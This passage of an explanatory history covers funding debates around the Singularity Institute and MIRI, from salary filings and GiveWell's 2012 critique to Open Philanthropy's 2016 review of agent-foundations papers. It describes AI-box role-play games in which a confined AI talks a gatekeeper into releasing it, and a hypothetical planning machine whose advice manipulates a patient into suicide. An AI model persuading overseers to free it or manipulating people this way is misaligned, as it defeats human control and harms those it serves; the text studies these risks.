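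Yudkowsky drew a salary from 2006. Brandon Reinhart, a reader of the institute's website LessWrong, studied the institute's filings for 2002 to 2009 and found in *SIAI* (2011) that Yudkowsky's salary rose 20% in 2008. In early 2011 it was about $80,000. The president, Michael Vassar, earned around $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000, while some junior researchers got room, board and $1,500 a month.

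Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer. One commenter had seen no sign that he was an especially strong programmer. Another replied that the right comparison was with what he would have earned if he had spent the previous decade in industry. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "on the critical path for our organizational mission" and that a smaller income would leave him with less time and energy, which future civilisations would look back on as incredibly stupid.

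The salary was modest by Bay Area standards, and nothing in the filings suggests that he was getting rich. But his argument supports a salary of $300,000 as well as it supports one of $80,000, and anyone who believes that the fate of the world depends on his own research could make it. To judge whether the salary was fair, a donor would have needed evidence that the research was advancing.

The small share of donations that reached Yudkowsky also mattered. His salary was about a twelfth of the institute's spending in 2011, and not all of it paid for work on Friendly AI, because in February of that year he was writing two books on rationality.

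### The theft

The institute reported a loss of $118,803 to theft in 2009, nearly a fifth of its gross receipts for the year and more than Yudkowsky's annual salary. A contractor had taken the money. A commenter under *SIAI Fundraising*, the first draft of Reinhart's study, wrote that the contractor's job required access to the accounts and that the controls on that access were inadequate. The commenter understood that in spring 2011 the case was still before a criminal court and most of the money was still missing.

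The institute responded by tightening its controls. Only the president and the chief operating officer kept full access to the accounts, and board members could watch transactions online and reviewed them at monthly meetings. By 2011 the board consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, so donors now held a majority on the body that employed the researcher. Few funders of a single person's research have that much control, although these three had joined because they already believed in the project.

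One reader of Reinhart's study argued that if a contractor could steal the institute's money, someone might also steal the code for an AI, so donors should demand the kind of security that laboratories use for deadly germs. Others replied that the institute handled its AI research separately and far more strictly, and that it was not yet building anything a thief could use.

### What the institute produced

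The institute's first large project was Flare, a programming language intended for building AI. Dmitriy Myshkin led the work from July 2001, and the institute cancelled it in 2003. Its representatives later told Karnofsky that Flare could have taken off, but that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to work on. They said frequent changes of direction like this were one reason the institute had few impressive achievements.

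After *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (2002), a theory of how the parts of a general intelligence fit together, then *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and later chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Nick Bostrom co-edited. He also ran role-playing games he called AI-box experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person, playing its gatekeeper, to release it. He won both games in 2002, and Timelines Wiki records a third win in 2005 against Carl Shulman. He later wrote that he had played five games and lost the last two. The games gave some support to his view that locking up a superintelligence would not keep people safe, since even a human player had talked his way out three times. But five games are a small sample, and the two losses show that the result depended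 on who was playing or what was at stake.

The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, in cooperation with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Admission was free until 2008, and by 2010 the event made a surplus. It drew press coverage and offered access to investors, as DeepMind's founders found. Reinhart counted it as the institute's clearest success because it brought together people interested in the problem at no net cost to other programmes. He acknowledged that the Summit itself would not produce any of the hard research.

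Yudkowsky spent most of his effort in the later 2000s on the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think clearly, which he finished in 2009. That year the institute launched LessWrong, a discussion site that became the centre of a community interested in rationality and AI risk. The institute also started a programme for visiting fellows, most of them students. Reinhart reproduces a list of ten papers and talks by the institute's people in 2009. The list includes papers by Shulman and co-authors on arms control and machine ethics, and a mathematical paper by Peter de Blanc on whether an idealised AI's calculations of expected value give a definite answer. The only item by Yudkowsky is a Summit talk on cognitive biases.

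Donors had paid for Yudkowsky's research since 2002, but by 2009 he had become mainly a writer and teacher. He was unusually good at both, though the Sequences were not a theory of Friendly AI. Nobody reading the 2004 appeal for his salary could have guessed that the Sequences would be its main result.

### A movement before a research team

The institute would not start building an AI until the theory was ready, and developing the theory required people of very rare ability, most of whom had never heard of the problem. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told his mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. A year later the institute had two confirmed members of its development team, one of them Yudkowsky, and was searching for "nothing less than the core team to fulfill our mission". The plan was for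 essays on clear thinking to attract suitable people, prepare them to take a strange argument seriously, and bring in donors.

By 2011 the plan was much the same. The institute's representatives described "evangelism" to Karnofsky as groundwork for a future Friendly AI team. Yudkowsky planned to attend a conference on general AI at Google to make connections for recruiting the team. It might cost several million dollars a year once the right people and theory were available.

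The strategy worked as fundraising. The fellows programme had almost paid for itself in donations, and the institute's total income rose by almost 80% between 2010 and 2012, although part of the rise came from selling assets. The strategy worked less clearly as recruitment, because after more than ten years there was still no team. Building a movement also drew the staff towards other subjects. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts, the Persistent Problems Group, to make sense of the research on questions such as diet and nutrition. He hoped it would prove that some people are better than others at making sense of the world. One commenter asked what this had to do with preventing existential risk, and became less hopeful about the institute.

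Donors had no good way to fund only the research until 2012, when the institute set up a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. In the same year it sold the Summit to Singularity University, an educational company in California. The filings for 2012 and 2013 include about $700,000 from sales of assets, presumably mostly from the Summit. If all of that had gone into the fund, it would have paid for a few months of the team the representatives had described. The institute then turned to research, mostly mathematical, under its new name.

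### What a donor could check

Reinhart downloaded eight years of the institute's public tax filings, copied the figures into a spreadsheet and compared them with his expectations. He had never given to the institute, but he had just pledged enough to send one person to its rationality training camp, so he was sympathetic to it. He had expected the institute to lose money, Yudkowsky to earn about $70,000, and most of the income to come from small donors. He was wrong on all three. The institute had run a surplus in every year but 2008, and it depended heavily on a few rich people. Its reserves would not have covered a year's spending.

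Reinhart also checked whether each year's closing balance matched the next year's opening balance, and found two mismatches. The closing balance for 2004 was wrong by a few dollars, probably because of a typing error, and the opening balance for 2005 was correct. The institute should have begun 2006 with $165,284 but reported $95,105, a gap of $70,179. Reinhart traced this to about $72,000 of programme costs in 2005 that someone had apparently left out of the balance, and concluded that no money was missing. This was a sensible reading of the documents, but he had only the institute's own figures. The earliest outside accountant's report posted on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* page covers 2012.

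Even honest filings were easy to misread. In his first draft, Reinhart reported that Yudkowsky had received an extra $83,934 in 2009 for completing the Sequences, which would have taken his pay to about $180,000. A past donor called this "the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI". Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his standard salary. Reinhart had counted the same money twice, once as salary and once as the cost of a programme, and he apologised. The 2009 salary of $95,550 also looked too high, because the payroll company had paid January 2010 early.

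Reinhart could find out what Yudkowsky earned to within a few thousand dollars, but not what he was working on. He wanted to know whether anyone was working on the research problems the institute had named, whether there was a plan for tackling them, and what the staff would immediately do with more money. He also asked how donors would verify the value of the core research in future years. He suggested that the institute itemise its programme costs and periodically tell supporters what its researchers were doing. Reporting on the research conflicted with the institute's fear of helping someone else build an unfriendly AI. One commenter observed that people far more often called Yudkowsky too secretive about his AI work than too open.

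Reinhart donated anyway, and gave more than he had pledged. His lifetime gifts have since reached $50,050, making him one of the institute's larger individual supporters. This suggests that the strategy of winning people over through rationality could pay for itself. He also recommended seeking expert advice on how to assess the institute from GiveWell, where Karnofsky had already begun looking into it.

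## GiveWell's decision not to recommend the Singularity Institute, 2011 to 2012

GiveWell spent its early years on charities whose results it could measure, mostly in global health and poverty, but some of its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky first answered them in *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post. He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he added that most arguments for preventing extinction seemed equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff. Such arguments give donors little help in choosing a particular project.

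### The interview of February 2011

Karnofsky then interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme, and some of his colleagues. They had no immediate plans for more money, so Karnofsky did not have to decide whether to send them new donors. He asked instead whether the institute was a "hold", meaning that existing donors should keep giving, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give.

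He accepted more of the institute's case than most outsiders did. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a Friendly one would do astronomical good, but he doubted that the institute's particular work would help. Because he knew little about AI research, he gave his own intuitions little weight and looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them for reasons like his own. Plenty of impressive people had spoken at the Singularity Summit, but few had said they supported the mission or thought the institute could carry it out.

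He therefore asked for impressive achievements, meaning things that many people have tried and few have managed. Patents, commercial products and publications would all count, though he doubted that the institute's existing papers, which were in philosophy, were relevant. He did not claim that building a Friendly AI required any of these, but he reasoned that the project depended on people with rare insight, who ought to be able to succeed at something outsiders can recognise. He thought that if the staff really understood general intelligence, they could build better speech recognition or translation software, which would bring in money and prestige and test them against something other than their own intuitions. The representatives were reluctant because they feared helping someone build an unfriendly AI, but they were already trying to publish in academic journals, and they called his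 view "a fair perspective as an outsider".

Karnofsky's test is a reasonable way to choose a researcher when nobody can judge the research. But a small team could spend years on translation software and learn nothing about Friendliness, and people who are good at making products may be bad at inventing a new kind of mathematics. Muehlhauser later said that most of the commercial ideas the institute had considered would have been large distractions. Still, the institute had no other test to offer, so a donor who rejected Karnofsky's had to go by whether the arguments seemed convincing.

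### Whether a proof could make an AI safe

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. By then GiveWell was considering causes of every kind, so he could no longer call the subject out of scope. He had also become more willing to trust his own judgement of the theory. After long conversations with supporters, and with outsiders who understood the issues, he had three objections and could find no clear published answer to them.

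In his first objection, Karnofsky assumed that everything goes to plan. The institute builds an AI far more intelligent than any human and gives it a "Friendly" utility function, a formula for scoring possible outcomes whose score the AI tries to maximise. The designers have an argument that the formula is safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people have checked it. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if the designers then switched the AI on.

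Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai, who compared the plan with cryptography, where researchers often prove that a scheme is secure and later find that the proof, or the definition of security behind it, is wrong. A commenter in the later debate gave the example of a proof that treats a calculation as pure mathematics that takes no time, when an attacker can measure how long a real chip takes and work out the secret key from that. Karnofsky listed comparable ways for a Friendly AI to fail. The formula might not express the values its designers had in mind, or it might express them perfectly when the values themselves were disastrous. The AI might also have a false model of the world, and the error might appear only after it had changed its surroundings a great deal. He called the plan "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", and thought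 complex plans usually fail unless people can try them and correct them.

Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), with contributions from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He argued that the project has a chance with a proof that an AI's self-modification is stable and is certain to fail without one, but that most of the safety has to come from choosing the right thing to prove. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 excellent people would miss something. Human wishes are complicated, he argued, but the number of traps must be limited because the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. Given two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses, he would have been fairly relaxed about the outcome.

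That last condition concedes much of Karnofsky's objection, which was that a wrong guess would be fatal. A finite problem can still be too hard for the people working on it. But Yudkowsky was right that there was little evidence for the 90% figure, and even a plan with a 10% chance of success is worth funding if every alternative is worse. Muehlhauser made roughly this argument in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He added to Karnofsky's list of possible failures that the whole idea of Friendly AI might be incoherent, but he thought the objection had force only if somebody had a safer plan. Karnofsky answered that there might be a safer plan nobody had thought of yet, and that in any case he believed he had one.

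### Tools and agents

Karnofsky called software like Google Maps a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. In general, a tool uses a fixed set of data to calculate which action would do best on some measure and shows the result with an explanation, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, so they could build a superhuman AI and leave out the instruction to act. Such a program would have no goals and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. People could read its plans, reject them and adjust it. They could also ask it how to build a safe agent, and its answers might make all earlier theory about Friendliness useless.

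The institute had written about "oracles", AIs with goals of their own that their makers confine and question, but Karnofsky found almost nothing by its staff about tools. The staff seemed to assume that any advanced AI would be an agent. If tools are safer, an institute that prepares people to build agents is making things worse. He concluded that if the institute's theory had any effect on the risk of extinction, it would raise that risk, though he thought it far more likely to have no effect.

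Karnofsky had already heard several replies from supporters. Some said that a sufficiently powerful AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. He answered that programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and keep the improved tool. Others said that rival teams would race to build agents to gain power. He agreed that they might, but thought that a team that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures would be more useful against it.

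Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* argued that "just show people the plan" is simple to say in English but very hard to turn into a program. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a loop that tries every possible action and reports the best, but no program can try every action. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. It took people about 30 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves and then to write a program that solves any position in 20. They did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new algorithms. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that plans better than people would have to do similar original research, and write its own code to do it.

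The machine would then have to explain its recommendations. When a chess program recommends a move, the full reason is a search through billions of possible sequences, which no person can read. If the programmers respond by scoring plans on how well people understand them, the machine is optimising human beliefs, and may do so in ways nobody wanted. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports with near certainty that the patient will soon die, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

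He also disputed that tools are the normal form of software, arguing that people remember the programs that require their input because those are the ones they see. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without user input, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them.

In the comments, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky debated the matter using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Karnofsky proposed building a workable approximation of AIXI that would compute its best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would have no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until its policies looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs. Its internal models could describe the world in any terms, so there would be nothing readable to print, and nobody knew how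 to give it a goal about the outside world. A complete list of a policy's effects would also be endless, so the machine would need some way to identify the ones that matter to people. If a plan for rescuing your grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection, the machine would report this only if it could tell that the music mattered.

Karnofsky answered that developers had overcome such problems many times, citing Google Maps, which does not think like a person but still explains its routes well. Yudkowsky distrusted the analogy and offered another, the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. That entry combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to work out why it had made a particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of working this out, and said he might look into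 it.

Yudkowsky made the stronger technical argument, because Karnofsky never described a tool precisely enough to show that it would be safe. Yudkowsky also argued that deciding whether tools are safer than agents takes the same skills as building a Friendly agent, so the world needs full-time specialists either way. This was weaker as an argument about funding, because a donor could agree and still doubt that the Singularity Institute was the right place to employ them.

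### A narrow mission or a broad one

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work would matter only if AI developed in a particular way. Computers already outdid people at some things and the list was growing steadily, so he saw no reason to expect a sudden jump to a machine better at everything. Specialised programs might first change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be obsolete. Intelligence and Friendliness might also prove hard to separate in practice. As far as he knew, the only way to judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was to see whether it helped people. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to look meaningless or unimportant. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

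Muehlhauser replied that the case did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people liked, and that research that could improve the odds of a good outcome was going undone. He said a Friendly AI team would not commit itself to one design. Its members would be experts on how AI affects the things humans value, and part of their job would be to work out which research was likely to stay relevant.

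This made the institute harder to refute but also harder to fund. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky distinguished three possible missions: building a Friendly AI, developing a theory of safe goals for others to use, and reducing the risks from AI by any means that work. An organisation that only develops a theory can promise particular results, and outsiders can compare it with its rivals. If the mission is to do whatever works, almost any activity fits it, and a donor has to rely on the people being exceptional. So the broader the mission, the more impressive Karnofsky wanted the organisation to be. Muehlhauser had cited the Sequences, the Summit and Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which attracted mathematicians and programmers, as evidence of the institute's quality. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did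 not think they were enough.

### The case against the organisation

Muehlhauser read a draft of the 2012 post and said its complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. He conceded the most on criticisms of the organisation itself.

Karnofsky thought that an institute which existed partly to warn people about AI should have been able to explain itself, and that such important claims, if well argued, should have won better endorsements. He gave little weight to the support of Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil because, as far as he knew, neither had publicly agreed with the institute's specific views. From their talks he gathered that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and that Kurzweil saw safety as a matter of openness and strong institutions. Muehlhauser admitted that the arguments were often vague and that, to his knowledge, the institute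 had not tried very hard to get endorsements. Its existing endorsements could also look stronger than they were. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky was told that Google's lead developer of general AI, Moshe Looks, had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser at first described Looks in similar terms, then corrected himself, saying that Google did not really have a general AI team.

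Karnofsky also complained that nobody could tell whether the institute was failing. Its strategic plan contained basic goals, such as a new website, and vague ones, such as publishing more papers. Its staff and supporters seemed to him to think they were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of them, but he didn't think they proved their author was rational, just as enjoyable essays about basketball wouldn't prove that he could play. He considered successful companies, prestigious awards or wealth better evidence. He worried that people who think they are more rational than their critics will dismiss criticism and hire people who already agree with them. Muehlhauser cited research that found rationality to be only a weak predictor of success, while Karnofsky thought it was a strong one among people as privileged as the institute's staff. Muehlhauser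 granted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated how rational they were.

Lastly, the staff seemed to spend little time on AI or the theory of Friendliness. Muehlhauser defended their other work as movement-building that had to come before a research team.

The most damaging evidence came from Muehlhauser himself, in a comment under Karnofsky's post. He had become executive director in November 2011 with no management experience. The improvements he then made, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper expense tracking, were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said the institute had never asked for their advice before. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things," he wrote. The case for donating assumes that a lack of money holds the researchers back, but Muehlhauser was saying that the institute had for years neglected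 things that cost very little.

Muehlhauser's comment also gave reason for optimism, since he had fixed many of these problems within months. By May 2012 the institute was publishing monthly progress reports and a list of the research problems it was working on, and he expected more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all previous years combined. He claimed only that the institute was reaching a basic level of competence. These changes began before Karnofsky's post, so the post did not prompt them. Donors could later find out who was doing what research at the institute, by then called MIRI, because Karnofsky asked about it in a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013). Yudkowsky was next going to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. A researcher named Paul was developing some mathematics that had come out of a workshop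 in November 2012.

### Why withhold the money

Karnofsky not only declined to recommend the institute but also thought that donors who accepted his arguments would serve its mission better by withholding their money. He argued that losing support would give the institute a reason to improve, and that if its theory encouraged people to build agents, less of that theory would be safer. He did not want the institute to close, and he thought the case for giving it some money was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. In a January 2012 comment on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that the institute's representatives had implied they could use extra funding but had shown no interest in explaining to him how they would use it.

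For people determined to reduce existential risk, Karnofsky suggested a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants to charities later. If they announced what the money was for, other organisations would have a reason to compete for it. Muehlhauser replied in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had donors, staff and experience with a cause that most people find strange. He also warned that the charity running such a fund could ignore the donor's wishes, but withdrew most of this objection after looking into it. Waiting makes sense only if there is a fair chance that a better organisation will appear, and Wei Dai asked what one that met Karnofsky's standard would look like and how likely it was to appear within five or ten years if donors set their money aside.

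Two readers of Muehlhauser's reply announced donations totaling $4,100 in the comments, although another said that Yudkowsky's reply had lowered his opinion of the institute. The institute's tax filings, as ProPublica lists them, show that donations rose by about half between 2011 and 2012, so nobody found out whether losing money would have improved the institute.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

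By 2016 Karnofsky had made the risks of advanced AI a priority at Open Philanthropy. He explained the reversal in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they ignore an argument they probably have a good answer to it. He had considered the tool idea a strong candidate, partly because his friends in technical fields found it intuitive. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 he met more people who worked on AI, and came to think that their colleagues had no such answer and were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it.

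Karnofsky was more surprised by the reception of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving an AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher criticise the book using anything like his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

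He also became less confident in tools. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, produced programs whose workings people could hardly understand. He had also relaxed his insistence on feedback after studying the history of philanthropy and laboratories such as Bell Labs, which produced great value with little competition or accountability. He thought MIRI had become more focused, too.

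Open Philanthropy's document is candid, but much of what persuaded Karnofsky was evidence that respected people took the argument seriously, which is the kind of evidence he had asked for in 2011. A funder who waits for it will tend to fund a cause late. Karnofsky saw this danger, and worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced other donors, so that the cause no longer needed the money. Experts' silence is evidence against an argument only if they have examined it. In 2012, Karnofsky could have checked whether they had by asking AI researchers what was wrong with the institute's case, as he and his colleagues did in 2014.

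The reversal was mainly about the cause. Karnofsky did not say that donors should have given more to the institute as it was in 2011, and Muehlhauser's account of how it was run suggests that donors were right to hesitate.

### The objections and the AI of 2026

Today's widely used AI systems differ from what either side imagined. Companies train a large language model to predict text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. The training uses numerical scores, but nobody writes a formula for what is good and installs it as the finished system's goal. Researchers have to find out by experiment what goals, if any, the system has.

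Karnofsky was right that planning and acting can be separated. The same model can suggest a change to a program for someone to review, or make the change itself. But he was wrong to expect that people would mostly stop at the suggestion. Once the models were good enough, companies connected them to websites, email and programming tools and let them carry out long tasks, because approving every step is slow. Yudkowsky's examples of car engines and trading programs had suggested this would happen, as had Muehlhauser's warning that six careful teams might build only tools and a seventh might still build an agent. Tools have also turned out to be less transparent than Karnofsky hoped. A language model can readily generate an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe the computation behind it.

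His case for trial and error has held up better. Companies release models, watch what goes wrong and correct it, and so far they have survived their mistakes. But people can still switch off and retrain these models. His first objection concerned a system that nobody could stop, and experience with today's models cannot show whether a theory worked out in advance would make such a system safe.

The forecast that Friendliness theory would become irrelevant was about half right. Companies make almost no use of proofs about self-modifying agents in getting their models to behave. But a well-funded research field now studies the difference between an AI that pursues what people want and one that does not, a distinction Karnofsky gave less than a 10% chance of mattering. AI already helps with some of that research, as he hoped, though the systems involved are agents that run the experiments themselves.

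## Open Philanthropy's technical review of MIRI, 2016 to 2017

When Karnofsky declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, he could judge its arguments and management, but it had produced little research. The institute, later renamed MIRI, had done technical research full time since 2013, so by 2016 there was more to review. Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy found the research especially hard to evaluate because MIRI worked outside academia and its papers often belonged to no established subfield, so few people clearly had the background to assess them. Open Philanthropy responded with an unusually thorough review and published much of it.

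### What MIRI was working on

The review covered agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal system should reason and act. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Researchers imagine trying to design an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, so that speed is no obstacle, and look for steps they still wouldn't know how to carry out. One such step is reasoning about mathematical facts that nobody has had time to work out.

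*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer whose output you have to guess. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, no amount of thinking will help. If it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, you already have all the information you need but haven't done the calculation. This second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory doesn't allow for it. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic any statement implies a true one. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners can't be that sure before they do the calculation, so they need rules for guessing sensibly until then.

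Garrabrant and colleagues proposed treating probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner buys and sells shares at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the statement. Suppose it prices "this digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents for every digit far along in the expansion. About a tenth of those digits are sevens, as far as anyone can tell, so a trader who sells one share per digit takes in 50 cents each time, pays out 10 cents on average, and gets rich. Pricing "it is a 7" and "it is an 8" at 60 cents each for the same digit is also a mistake, because a trader who sells both collects $1.20 and never owes more than $1.

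A reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount. The rule covers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means that the amount of calculation doesn't explode. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard and proved that any reasoner meeting it has many good properties. For example, the reasoner learns to price the sevens at about 10 cents and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. They called the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and its guarantees apply only in the long run.

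Soares expected any general AI to face questions it couldn't fully calculate, and he doubted that people could make such a system reliable without understanding in principle how it should handle them. He did not expect advanced AI to run on formal logic, but logic was the simplest setting in which to study the problem.

### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a system can reason about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four results that had been written up. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside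 reviewers.

Beckstead explained in an email, which Soares later published, that the outsiders would judge the reasoning, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited time. The advisors would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's programme and whether more of the same would reduce the risk from AI. This division was sensible because a professor of logic can say whether a theorem is hard to prove without having a view on superintelligence. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

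The choice of papers was less satisfactory. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. MIRI considered logical induction its best result, but had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation. Soares had also suggested a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, the question of whether agents can learn to predict one another when each is modelling the others. He thought it had at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, a better chance than any of the five papers the reviewers received instead.

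Nearly everyone qualified to judge MIRI was either a collaborator or a competitor. Christiano had written a 2015 paper with two MIRI researchers, and Open Philanthropy preferred newer staff partly to avoid work he might have contributed to. The four advisors had also just published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with two other researchers. That paper took a quite different approach from MIRI's, based on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund related work, as MIRI (2016) noted when announcing the grant. In an anonymous review, one advisor recommended research by Christiano and Steinhardt as a better way to attack MIRI's problem, but called the list of recommendations "very biased". Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy by then but took no part in deciding the grant. None of this shows that anyone judged unfairly, but the advisors had already chosen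 a different approach when they questioned the relevance of MIRI's work.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy published reviews of three papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The best received, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that replaces itself. Such a program might be designed to install a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version would have to check its successor the same way. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool for a setup in which a program that can go through *n* rounds of such checking hands over to one that can go through *n* − 1. Each extra round requires a stronger mathematical assumption. The outside reviewer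 estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone, though nobody had yet tried them on a real self-updating program.

Two advisors then considered whether the same paper, which had done best on difficulty, mattered for safety, and they disagreed. One found it about as promising as other AI safety research. The other thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research, because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb and to use proofs only when convenient.

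The other two papers fared worse. "Inductive Coherence" describes a way to make probabilities respect the logical relations between statements before anyone has proved them. One outside reviewer objected that the algorithm was extremely slow and that a user who stopped it early probably couldn't know how far its current answer was from the final one. The other reviewer wanted an example in which it gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not, and Soares agreed that the lack of one was a weakness. An advisor said that the paper's guarantees concern the probabilities a system eventually assigns, so a system could meet them and still treat a false statement as certain when it has to act. The advisor thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result.

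The third paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about learning to make predictions when the correct answers arrive very late. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert might need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found several gaps in MIRI's proof. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications.

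These two reviewers also contradicted each other about earlier work. One believed this was the only paper to consider delays without an upper limit, while the other cited earlier results that covered some such cases and said MIRI had described one of them wrongly. The more detailed reviewer asked why MIRI had not tried a standard method that trusts forecasters according to their past record. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. Qualified reviewers could miss things even when reading carefully, but both reviewers and Soares agreed that the result was easy.

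He defended the two papers as a pair. One gives a method that respects logic, the other a method that respects statistical patterns, and the simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible. Trying to reconcile them led to logical induction. If that is right, the reviewers missed most of the papers' value by reviewing them separately. MIRI conceded that its explanations might be to blame.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. It also tentatively concluded that the programme had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced all of today's leading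 AI systems, so that scenario now looks the most likely.

The advisors also estimated how much work the results represented, which Open Philanthropy summarised as the output of "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" over one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. For comparison, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. But the estimate covers only the reviewed results. It may also be unfair because graduate students usually work on problems that their field has already defined, while much of MIRI's effort went into working out what the problems were.

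### MIRI's forecast of its own reviews

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them and to suggest a better test if it had one. Soares replied with probabilities, which he said he had not thought about very hard.

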